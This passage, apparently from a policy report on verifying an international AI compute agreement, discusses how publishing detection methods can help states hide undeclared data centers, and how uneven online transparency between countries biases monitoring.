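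Publishing the evidence also shows evaders what to hide. If a body explains that moving fans revealed an undeclared site, owners of other sites may cover theirs. Baker and colleagues suggest opening some methods to public scrutiny and keeping others confidential. The OPCW similarly redacts paragraphs from its published findings and puts them in an annex that all member states can read. But the accused state is usually a member, so it can read the annex too. A body would have to assume that any method it uses in a published case will work less well afterwards.

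Uneven coverage is the hardest objection to answer. An American data center may leave permits, local news stories and court filings, while a Chinese one may leave a notice that foreign readers cannot open. A body that relied on whatever it found online would question open countries most often and reward governments for publishing less. To reduce this bias, an agreement could require every party to declare its large sites in the same format, so that the body would test declarations instead of depending on local transparency. The body could photograph all declared sites on the same schedule. It could also publish an estimate of how much compute it can see in each country, so that nobody mistakes a lack of findings for evidence of compliance.

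These measures would work best for declared sites. For undeclared ones, the body would still depend on chip records, insiders and chance discoveries, all of which would be scarcer in the countries that publish least.
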